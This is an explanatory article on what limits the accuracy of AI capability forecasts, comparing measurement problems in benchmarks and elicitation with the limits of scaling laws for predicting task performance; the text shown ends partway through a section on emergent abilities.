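# What limits the accuracy of forecasts of AI capabilities: measurement or scaling theory

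## What is a forecast of AI capabilities, and where can error enter it?

A forecast of AI capabilities predicts what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, or when they will be able to do a given task. Capability here means what a model can do when it is used well, which may be more than any one test shows. Forecasters survey experts, pool bets on prediction markets, project the computing power that will go into new models, or extend past trends in test scores. Governments and companies plan around these forecasts, which change a lot. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a large survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey held the year before.

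Forecasters of AI capabilities disagree about why their predictions miss. Some blame the tests, saying that evaluators run models badly, the questions are flawed, and the scores are noisy. Others say the problem is more fundamental, because nobody can derive what a model will be able to do from the computing power and data used to train it.

### From a model to a date

Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. On January 14, 2026, she predicted that by the end of the year the best model would have a "time horizon" of 24 hours on METR's software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. It measures how hard the tasks are, and the model itself may finish them much faster. Cotra put the 20th percentile of her forecast at about 15 hours and the 80th at about 40 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities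 (again)*). The best measured model at the time was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at roughly five hours.

Developers first pretrain a model by feeding a neural network enormous amounts of text and adjusting it until it predicts well what comes next. Training compute is the amount of calculation used in training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, the largest training runs now probably exceed 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Developers then post-train the model by refining it on selected examples or rewarding it for good outputs, such as a mathematical answer that a program can check.

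The resulting model still only produces text. To fix a bug in a large program, it needs a scaffold, which is a program around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop to act in. Evaluators choose the scaffold, write the prompts, and decide how many attempts and how much computation to allow. This work of bringing out what a model can do is called elicitation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR's staff tune the setup on a small practice set before the real test. They then run the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and use its successes and failures to estimate the task length at which it would succeed half the time.

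Cotra started from a score of five hours. Time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, so she doubled five hours twice to get 20, then raised her forecast to 24 because growth might have sped up recently. She predicted the time horizon at a chosen date, but many forecasts use the same trend to predict when AI will reach a chosen level.

Other forecasts involve more steps. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues predicted a model's Elo rating, a number computed from people's votes between pairs of answers, from its release date, and then predicted its benchmark score from that rating. For SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, they predicted 54% by January 2026 for models in a simple scaffold and 87% for models in the best public ones. Both predictions are for the same date and benchmark,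 so most of the 33-point gap comes from how hard people try to get the model to perform.

### What a score is made of

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, puts everything that stands between a model and its score into one line. Without the subscripts for the model and the date, it reads

$$Y = h_{b,v}(\theta;\; p, r, j) + \varepsilon$$

or, in words, score = h(ability; protocol, inference budget, judge) + error.

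*Y* is the score the evaluator writes down, such as the five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Theta (θ) is the ability behind that score, which nobody observes directly. Costa allows that θ may be several numbers instead of one. One reason to expect this is that current models do well on some hard problems and fail at some easy ones.

The function *h* converts ability into a benchmark score, where *b* is the benchmark and *v* is its version. When METR replaced its first suite of tasks with a larger one in January 2026, *h* changed, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from about 4 hours 48 minutes to about 5 hours 20 minutes even though the model was the same. The function can also flatten out once models solve nearly every task in a benchmark, so that further ability adds almost nothing to the score. This is called saturation. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were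 unreliable with its suite at the time.

The next term, *p*, is the protocol, meaning the prompts, tools and scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the plain scaffold of Pimpale and colleagues, and 62.2% in the best public scaffold known to use it. The term *r* is the inference budget, the computation a model may use while it works. Evaluators often count it in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Pimpale and colleagues stopped each run at 50 messages or two million tokens. The strongest scaffolds tend to allow more computation as well as better prompts, so it is hard to tell how much of the 29-point difference between the two scores comes from *p* and how much from *r*.

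The judge, *j*, is whoever or whatever decides whether an answer is a success. Automatic tests may pass code that an experienced engineer would send back. METR found that the success rates it measured dropped substantially when it assessed the work as a whole instead of scoring it with an algorithm.

The remaining term, ε (epsilon), is the error, which is the variation that would occur even if everything else stayed the same. METR usually runs a model six times on each task. Of the 19 tasks in its suite that would take a person more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved four in every run and ten more in only some runs. A score based on one run of each task would therefore have depended partly on luck.

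Costa offers the equation as an accounting identity that lays out the assumptions behind a trend, and does not estimate it from data. It is useful mainly when a score goes up. Suppose a company reports that its new model beats the old one by ten points, and that it also used a newer scaffold and a larger token budget. The improvement in *Y* is real, but we don't know how much of it comes from θ. A forecaster who draws a line through both points attributes all of it to θ without noticing.

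According to Costa, a dated forecast needs three more things: a precisely stated target, an axis along which to measure progress, and a rule for when a threshold counts as crossed. Cotra's target was the longest 50% time horizon on METR's suite, and her axis was the calendar. Forecasters can use training compute instead only if they know both the compute and the score for the same models, and Costa found few such cases in the public record. Pimpale and colleagues used release dates for much the same reason, though compute may seem the better axis because it is an input to a model and time is not. The calendar is then a proxy for all the money and ideas that arrived each month, and anyone who extends the trend line assumes that they will keep arriving at the same pace.

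### Errors of level and errors of slope

These sources of error do different amounts of damage, and a little arithmetic shows how much. Suppose the time horizon today is *H*<sub>0</sub> hours and doubles every *T* months. After *t* months it will be

$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}$$

To find when it reaches a target *H*\*, set *H*(*t*) equal to *H*\* and solve for *t*:

$$t^* = T \cdot \log_2\!\left(\frac{H^*}{H_0}\right)$$

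The base-2 logarithm counts doublings. Going from 10 hours to 160 hours, roughly a working month, is a 16-fold increase, or four doublings. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, the 160-hour target is 4 × 3.6 = 14.4 months away.

Now suppose the test understated the model, and the true horizon today is *k* times the measured one. Replacing *H*<sub>0</sub> with *kH*<sub>0</sub> gives

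$$t = T \cdot \log_2\!\left(\frac{H^*}{H_0}\right) - T \cdot \log_2 k$$

If the measured level is wrong by a factor of *k*, the date moves by *T* × log<sub>2</sub>*k* for any target, whether 20 hours or 2,000. An error of a factor of two shifts the date by one doubling time, 3.6 months. The model reaches 160 hours after 10.8 months if the test showed half the model's true horizon, and after 18 months if it showed double.

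An error in the doubling time *T*, by contrast, grows with the number of doublings left. If the true doubling time is *T*′, the date is off by (*T*′ − *T*) times that number. With a true doubling time of seven months, the four doublings to 160 hours take 28 months instead of 14.4.

| Target, starting from 10 hours | Doublings | Months if T = 3.6 | Shift if today's level is wrong by a factor of two | Months if T is really 7 | Error from the wrong T |
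|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 1 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 7 | 3.4 |
| 40 hours | 2 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 14 | 6.8 |
| 160 hours | 4 | 14.4 | 3.6 | 28 | 13.6 |
| 640 hours | 6 | 21.6 | 3.6 | 42 | 20.4 |

At one doubling, the two errors affect the forecast by about the same amount. Beyond that, the error in the slope has the larger effect, and at six doublings its effect is more than five times as large as the other's.

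Both mistakes are plausible. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. A systematic error in those times as large as the spread between individual people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which equals 4.3 months of progress at a doubling time of *T* = 3.6 months. The doubling time itself changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

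The doubling time also depends on the choice of years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced the time horizon, reported a doubling time of 212 days for 2019 to 2025 and 118 days for the period since 2024. For 2025 alone, it was about three and a half months. In the footnotes to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra calculates that, starting from five hours, these doubling times would have implied time horizons of about 16, 43 and 54 hours, respectively, at the end of 2026. Using METR's new estimate of the starting level instead of its old one would have raised her answer by 11%. The task suite also affects the doubling time somewhat. For models since 2023, METR (2026) reported a doubling time of 165 days on its old suite and 131 days on its new one.

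Bad measurement can cause errors of slope as well as level, so an error of slope doesn't necessarily come from missing theory. A test that understates every model by the same factor doesn't change the slope, but one that understates newer models more than older ones makes it too shallow. If the horizon really doubles every 3.6 months, or 3.33 times a year, and over that year the tests go from accurate to too low by a factor of two, the record misses one doubling and the measured doubling time is 5.1 months. ErnestScribbler describes a possible bias of this sort that the available data could not rule out. If METR hired stronger experts to time the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the models able to do them would look weaker.

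Nor does a perfect measurement of *T* settle the future. It describes the years that produced the data, and the pace can change afterwards.

### Three explanations for the misses

Costa argues that measurement is the main limit. He objects that forecasters fit a curve, report a narrow range of dates, and treat that range as if it covered changes in the test and in how people ran it. Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability*. Claims that progress is exponential, or that it has hit a wall, require a scale on which each step means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Lewis holds that no such scale exists for AI capability, and that every available measure distorts capability in some unknown way. Sarma and colleagues, in a review whose text language models largely drafted under human direction, add that leading benchmarks often saturate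 within two years of release, and that training data for many models has included test questions.

If measurement error is what limits forecasts, better measurements should make them more accurate. One could test this by taking a prediction that missed, rerunning the old and new models with the same care and budget, removing the faulty questions, and checking whether the forecast error shrinks. If the scores changed but the error remained, that would be evidence against this view.

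Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate a model's size, data and compute to its performance. People who blame missing theory point out that these laws work best for predicting pretraining loss, the model's average error in guessing the next token. Users care more about tasks such as writing code or passing a medical exam, and there is no accepted way to derive performance on those tasks from loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that researchers cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will appear. It gives the example of adding large numbers, where performance jumped once people prompted models to work step by step. But what changed there was the prompt, which is *p* in Costa's equation, so someone who blames measurement could also claim this case. The report also notes that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

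A forecast that fails even under clean measurement conditions would be good evidence that scaling theory limits accuracy. In such a test, the protocol stays the same throughout, the questions are reliable, there is little noise, and the loss matches the formula's prediction, but the task score differs from its forecast. If a simple formula starts to predict well once someone cleans up the scores, theory was less of an obstacle than it seemed.

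Misjudging future investment or the pace of AI research may cause more error than either measurement or scaling theory. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, and that growth depends on companies continuing to pay for it. The safety report estimated the computing cost of a leading training run at around $500 million and projected $1–10 billion for the next generation. Investors could stop funding these runs if they see too little revenue. AI systems could also take over more of AI research and speed it up. A pilot study asked how likely it was that six years' worth of progress would fit into two. The median answer was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records.

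New methods can have the same effect as increased spending. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's data, calculates that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have since grown tenfold. It expects growth to slow again once reinforcement learning, the reward-based kind of post-training, takes up a sizable share of compute spending. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) models recent gains as the product of better base models and better reasoning, and presents a plateau as a highly plausible alternative to continued exponential growth. Its estimates all come from the data used to fit its model, which has more adjustable parameters than METR's trend, so a good fit is only weak evidence for the model so far.

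On this account, forecasts should be accurate while spending and methods are stable, and fail around the dates when either changed. A fairly direct way to separate part of this account from the theory view is to rerun an old compute-based forecast, replacing only the compute its author expected with the compute that companies actually used. If the predicted scores are now correct, the forecaster understood the models well enough but misjudged the budgets. If they are still wrong, the error came from the formula, a method invented after the forecast was made, or the test.

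## How well do scaling laws predict performance on real tasks?

A forecast based on compute starts with a formula for pretraining loss. As a model reads a text, it gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large amount of text, so better guesses mean a lower loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. They described the final losses with this formula:

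$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss a perfect model would still have, because no reader can know exactly which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the extra loss from using a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from training on finite data. Researchers find *E*, *A*, *B* and the two exponents by fitting the formula to existing training runs.

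*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fits the formula to C4, a large collection of web pages, and gets *E* = 1.869, *A* = 521, *B* = 1,488, and 0.353 for both exponents. For a model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the loss is 1.869 + 0.349 + 0.347 = 2.565. Making both the model and the data ten times larger takes about 100 times the compute and lowers the loss to 2.178. Another 100-fold increase in compute lowers it to 2.006. The average probability (geometric mean) that the model gives the correct token rises from 7.7% to 11.3% and then to 13.5%, and under the formula it can never pass 15.4%.

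The formula also shows how to spend a budget. Training takes roughly 6*ND* operations, so with a fixed amount of compute *C*, a larger model has to make do with less data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best split by substituting *D* = *C*/6*N* into the formula and setting the derivative with respect to *N* to zero. This gives

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

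If the exponents are equal, the two terms have to be the same size. With the C4 values, that happens at about 20 tokens per parameter, whatever the compute budget. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their own version of this result against Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same compute to train Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

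The formula extrapolates fairly well. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted it to Hoffmann and colleagues' training runs for models with up to four billion parameters. The fitted formula predicted the losses of their larger models with an average error of 1.34%, and a version with added curvature reduced the error to 0.79%. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), a similar formula accurately predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most 1/10,000 of its compute.

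These percentages make the formula look a little more accurate than it is, because most of the loss is the constant *E*. In the C4 example, an error of 1.34% at a loss of 2.178 is as large as the improvement from using about 1.75 times as much compute. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found that the formula's predictions got worse as the compute gap between the fitted and the predicted models widened.

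### Why loss follows a power law

Theorists have several explanations for the shape of the scaling curve. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) treats a network as a way of approximating a smooth function. If the data vary in only *d* independent directions, they lie on a *d*-dimensional surface, which a network with *N* parameters can divide into roughly *N* patches, each about *N*<sup>−1/*d*</sup> wide. If the network fits a flat piece to each patch, the squared error shrinks with the fourth power of the patch width, so the loss falls as *N*<sup>−4/*d*</sup>.

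In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that knowledge consists of discrete skills and that networks learn the most frequently used ones first. Suppose also that the *k*-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*<sup>α+1</sup>. A network that has learned the first *n* skills still makes errors wherever it needs a later one, and adding up the frequencies of those later skills gives a remaining loss proportional to 1/*n*<sup>α</sup>. Any one skill can then appear suddenly while the total loss declines smoothly.

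*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives both explanations as limiting cases of one model of how data cluster. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) gets a power law from superposition, in which networks represent more features than their internal representations have dimensions. It describes several earlier explanations as heuristic toy models.

None of these theories predicts which tasks a model will be able to do. The skills account comes closest, but it doesn't specify which skills a coding test requires or how common each skill is in the training data, and both are needed to forecast a model's score on the test.

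### From compute to loss to accuracy

Task scores are harder to predict than loss for two reasons. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, while a test of chemistry or programming depends on a small part of what the model has learned. Most tests also mark each answer as right or wrong, so the probability a model gives the right answer can rise steadily for a long time before its score changes. Some developers therefore predict this probability first and then convert it into accuracy.

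Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes one such forecast. Meta trained small models, with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, at compute budgets from 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> operations and found the best model size for each budget. It extended that trend to its planned budget of 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which suggested training a model with 402 billion parameters on 16.55 trillion tokens. Meta then trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens.

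Meta then forecast the big model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school multiple-choice science questions. It first fitted a straight line relating training compute to the negative log-likelihood of the correct answers, which is the loss measured only on those answers. Next, it fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, relating that loss to accuracy. For this second fit it added its older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small ones and so filled in more of the curve. The forecast was only slightly too low, even though the big model used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of the small ones.

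The extrapolation was long, but the ARC Challenge score was easy to predict. The finished chat model scores 96.9%, and a sigmoid is nearly flat that close to its maximum, so a forecaster could have made a large error in predicting the loss and still come close to the right score.

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested the two-stage method on more tasks by predicting the performance of two open OLMo 2 models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The predictions were based on a "ladder" of 16 small models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained for four different lengths of time. Training the whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute used for the two target models.

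For the first stage, they used the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, but with the loss on a task's correct answers in place of the loss on general text. For the second, they fitted

$$\text{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}} + b$$

to about 1,400 snapshots saved during the ladder's training. The constants *a*, *b*, *k* and *L*<sub>0</sub> set the height, floor, steepness and midpoint of the sigmoid. A weak model has a high loss and guesses at random, and a strong one has a low loss and approaches 100%.

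On four of the eight tasks, the forecasts for both models were within two percentage points of the actual accuracy. These included MMLU, which has questions from 57 academic subjects, and HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible ending for a short description. The average error over all eight tasks was 3.8 points for the smaller model and 4.2 for the larger. The forecasts were worst on ARC Challenge, which Meta had predicted well, with errors of about 17% of the true score.

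Errors in the two stages can compound. For the 7-billion-parameter model on ARC Challenge, the predicted loss was off by 7.0%, and the accuracy curve was off by 7.6% even when Bhagia and colleagues gave it the true loss. Together, the two stages were off by 16.9%. But on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, an 11.7% error in the loss shrank to 4.2% in the final score.

Some of the scaling law's apparent failure may come from fitting curves to noisy measurements. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much task loss varied over the last ten checkpoints of one of their largest ladder models. The accuracy curve's predictions tended to be worst on the tasks where the loss varied most, with a correlation of 0.82 over ten tasks.

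### How often the trend holds

Good results on a few benchmarks might not be typical. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined 46 tasks on which Samir Gadre and colleagues had tested models of different sizes. On 18 of them (39%), performance followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, performance was noisy, showed no trend, got worse with scale, changed direction partway, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

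Lourie and colleagues also found that small changes in set-up could alter a trend. To compare models trained on different data, researchers have to measure each model's loss on the same text. The team compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large text dataset. When they measured loss on C4, both groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured it on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models looked much better at any given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which training data looked better. Only the measured losses changed in these comparisons, since the models and their task scores were the same each time.

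Other differences came from how two research groups set up the same test. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a project by Ian Magnusson and colleagues. On CommonsenseQA, performance rose and fell as scale increased in the data from Gadre and colleagues, but followed a clean trend in the data from Magnusson and colleagues. The first group used fewer answer choices, and the setups also differed in architecture and formatting. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the data from Magnusson and colleagues showed no trend because their models covered too narrow a range of losses for one to be visible.

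The 39% includes only tasks that closely fit one kind of line, and a task that doesn't fit can still be predictable with another formula. For example, Lourie and colleagues class a sudden S-shaped rise as irregular, while Bhagia and colleagues fit S-shaped curves. The BoolQ case also shows that a trend can be missing because of something the experimenters did. But assuming without checking that a task will scale smoothly is risky.

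### Predicting accuracy directly

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic. Working at Apple, they left out the middle stage and related accuracy *Q* directly to training compute *C*:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

The formula has only two constants to fit and produces an S-shaped curve, in which scores rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, without a jump. If α is about 0.15, 100 times more compute halves −log *Q*. Halving the logarithm of a number is the same as taking its square root, so a model that scores 30% would improve to 55%, then 74%, then 86% with each 100-fold increase. With 100 times less compute it would score 9%, and with 10,000 times less, 0.8%.

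OpenAI had used nearly the same formula for GPT-4. Before training finished, it predicted how often the model would solve problems from HumanEval, which asks for short Python functions. It made these predictions from the results of models trained with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the group whose result OpenAI shows. OpenAI reports that its predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The method needed problems that even the small models could solve occasionally, since OpenAI could not estimate success rates very close to zero.

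Krajewski and colleagues tested the formula more broadly, in 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion training tokens. They evaluated the models on 12 benchmarks. For the main test, they used 20 training tokens per parameter. They rescaled multiple-choice scores so that random guessing counted as zero, and dropped runs that scored less than five points above chance. They then fitted the formula to runs with up to 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations and predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute.

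The mean error was 2.0 points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, followed by 3.0 points on HellaSwag. The smallest was 0.5 points, on the science questions of SciQ. On LBPP, a coding benchmark with low scores, the error was only 1.5 points, but that was 13% of the true score.

In a separate comparison, the direct formula had a mean error of 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-stage method had errors of 4.4 and 4.7. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to errors building up across the stages. Bhagia and colleagues found the opposite, with errors above 30 points when predicting accuracy in a single step. The choice of formula and of which runs to include probably matters more than the number of stages.

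A factor of 6.7 is also a modest extrapolation. At a rate of fivefold a year, the largest training runs grow by that much in about 14 months. A two-point error over that period is good, but we can't infer from it how accurate the formula would be over five years.

### One recipe or many

These results are compatible. Krajewski and colleagues kept almost everything fixed, including the architecture, training recipe and data mixture. They fitted separate curves for a second dataset, so each curve compares models that differ only in scale. Lourie and colleagues saw trends reverse when they compared models trained on different data, losses measured on different texts, or results from two research projects.

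More recent work supports this explanation. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite evidence that models with the same pretraining loss have similar capabilities if they learned from the same data, even if their sizes and architectures differ. Loss is a much less reliable guide to capabilities when the training data differ. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, measured the loss of 18 reasoning models from six families on ordinary web text. The rank correlation between that loss and the models' scores on six hard benchmarks was only 0.36, where 1 would be a perfect match.

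Lourie, Hu and Cho found that most tasks lacked a close linear fit even with the same training data and the same text for measuring loss, so a fixed recipe can't be the whole explanation. The choice of tasks probably accounts for much of the rest. Their 46 tasks included some from BIG-bench, a large and varied collection of tests. Krajewski and colleagues used 12 popular benchmarks and removed the runs that scored near chance, where scores are flattest and noisiest. The two groups also measured success differently. A bumpy upward trend may not count as a close fit, but it can still give a forecast accurate to within a few points.

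Which result matters more depends on who is forecasting. A company that plans to train a larger version of its own model can keep the training recipe fixed and run the small experiments itself. An outsider forecasting what the best model from any company will do next year has to account for many training recipes, and often doesn't know the models' sizes or training data.

### Getting more out of small models

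Three papers from 2026 try to make predictions from small models more reliable. *Small-Scale Experiments* argues that researchers often miss scaling laws because they haven't sufficiently tuned settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. The paper fits scaling laws for loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tests them on models with up to 268 million. When only four settings were tried at each model size, no law was visible. With 64, a law appeared but was imprecise, and with 256 it became accurate.

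Small models need careful tuning because they are more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries only a handful of settings at each size will therefore tend to underestimate how well the small models can perform, which distorts the slope of the line fitted across model sizes.

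Extrapolating too far is risky even with careful tuning. The same researchers fitted the law several times to independent samples of runs. The curves agreed near the data but spread apart at larger scales, mainly because the fits gave different values of *E*, the loss that no amount of compute can remove. When they compared two ways of arranging a network's layers, their assumption about *E* changed which one they predicted would eventually perform better.

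Another problem is that small models often score near zero on hard tests, which leaves no trend to extend. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get around this by making the test easier in small steps. In one version, the model sees the first part of a worked solution. In another, it sees the whole solution with some of the words hidden. In a third, a stronger model that has seen the solution helps to choose each token. Accuracy rises smoothly as the hints get stronger, and a stronger hint has much the same effect as a larger model. In its simplest form, their formula is

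$$Q = \sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)$$

where σ is the sigmoid function, *C* is the logarithm of compute or model size, and *H* is the strength of the hint. They fit the formula to small models at every hint level, then set *H* to zero to predict how a large model will do on the original test.

One test of the hinted method used Delphi, a series of open models with training budgets from 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>23</sup> operations. The largest model scored 25.9% on GSM8K. Using only models with at most 1/1,000 of that model's compute, the hinted method predicted its score to within three points, while a standard sigmoid fit was 13 points too low. Across GSM8K and two harder benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In another case, the standard method used two small Qwen2.5 models with scores near zero to predict that a larger model would score nearly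 100% on a math competition, but the larger model scored 12%.

This is good evidence for the view that measurement limits forecast accuracy, because both methods fit an S-shaped curve to the same small models and differ mainly in how much information the tests bring out. Random variation between training runs mattered too. When the researchers used only one run at most of the Delphi budgets instead of averaging three, the mean error over all their GSM8K forecasts rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. However, Delphi was the only one of their five model families that its developers had trained as a scaling series with a single data recipe, and all the forecasts were for models that already existed.

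Patel and colleagues also use worked solutions, but they test how well the model predicts each token of a solution rather than whether it can solve the problem. They give it a solution written by an expert (in practice, a stronger AI model) and record, for instance, how often the expert's token is among its top five guesses. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the solution's tokens fairly well.

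They tested this on a single training run of OLMo-3-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. They used snapshots from the first 80,000 steps to predict its accuracy on ten benchmarks after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. The typical error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for predictions from ordinary loss and 5.5 from compute. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, however, the method was off by 6.9 points, while the forecast from compute was almost exactly right.

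| Forecast | Target's compute, relative to the largest model used for the fit | Error |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4 on part of HumanEval | at least 1,000 times | small, except on the easiest problems |
| Meta: Llama 3 on ARC Challenge | 3,800 times (first stage) | slightly too low |
| Bhagia and colleagues: 13-billion model, 8 tasks | about 200 times | 4.2 points on average |
| Krajewski and colleagues: 12 benchmarks | up to 6.7 times | 2.0 points on average |
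| Patel and colleagues: later in one training run, 10 benchmarks | about 18 times | 2.4 points on average |
| van Adrichem and colleagues: largest Delphi model on GSM8K | 1,000 times | less than 3 points |

The longest extrapolations in the table don't have the largest errors, but they each cover only one benchmark. The forecasts that cover many benchmarks extrapolate much less far, except for the one by Bhagia and colleagues, which also has the largest average error.

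### What the laws leave out

Almost all of these forecasts are for models that have only been pretrained, and none is for a model that uses tools. Most people, however, use post-trained models, often inside a scaffold.

In 2023, OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exams, on average, before and after post-training. Developers have since relied on reinforcement learning for much of their progress in reasoning, which scaling laws fitted only to pretraining runs don't account for. Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that post-training can change accuracy and may require new variables. Van Adrichem and colleagues forecast the performance of post-trained models, but only from smaller models in the same family. This can work when the developer trains every size in much the same way, but it can't predict the effect of a new kind of post-training.

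Changes in training data cause similar problems. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on C4, the models' scores on code and math fell to chance, although performance on general questions still scaled smoothly. A change that improves a small model may also do nothing for a large one. When Meta added GSM8K's training problems near the end of pretraining, its 8-billion-parameter model's score on that benchmark improved by 24%. The gain for the 405-billion-parameter model was negligible, so a forecast based on the smaller model's gain would have been far too optimistic.

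Researchers have made some progress on predicting which training data will work best. Patel and colleagues used tiny models to rank 25 collections of text by how well a one-billion-parameter model would perform after training on each. They ordered more than 85% of pairs correctly, using about 1/100,000 of the larger model's training compute. The ranking can help a developer choose among the collections, but it doesn't predict the larger model's scores, and the tests were all multiple choice.

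The laws are even less useful for predicting the effects of tools and inference compute. Krajewski and colleagues extended their formula to cover repeated attempts at HumanEval problems, where a model succeeds if any attempt passes, and predicted the results with a mean error of 2.8 points. None of these papers fitted a law for models that search files, run programs and correct their own mistakes over several hours. Yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores in two scaffolds differed by 29 points, many times the average error of the direct formula. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that hints could also work for such tasks, by replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish, but they have not tried it.

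## How much of the error in scaling predictions comes from the benchmark?

Researchers can test how much a benchmark contributes to a failed prediction by changing only how they score the same models. If a new scoring rule turns an erratic trend into a smooth one, the models were improving steadily and the old rule hid it. The longest dispute over whether scoring explains erratic trends is about "emergent abilities".

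In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. They list dozens of cases. GPT-3, an early series of OpenAI models, got almost no simple arithmetic right until training compute reached about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, and then improved sharply. On MMLU, models trained with about 10<sup>22</sup> operations scored no better than guessing, but models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute scored far higher.

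These jumps can also mislead people about what a model lacks. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was the problem and suggested training a model of similar size with a different design. Google later used the same general design for PaLM, and the largest PaLM model beat chance with about eight times GPT-3's training compute.

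### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that researchers create many of these jumps by marking each answer as entirely right or entirely wrong. Suppose an answer is *L* tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability *p*. If the errors are independent, the probability that the whole answer is right is

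$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{L}$$

For a ten-token answer, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer | Answers that are entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 59.9% |

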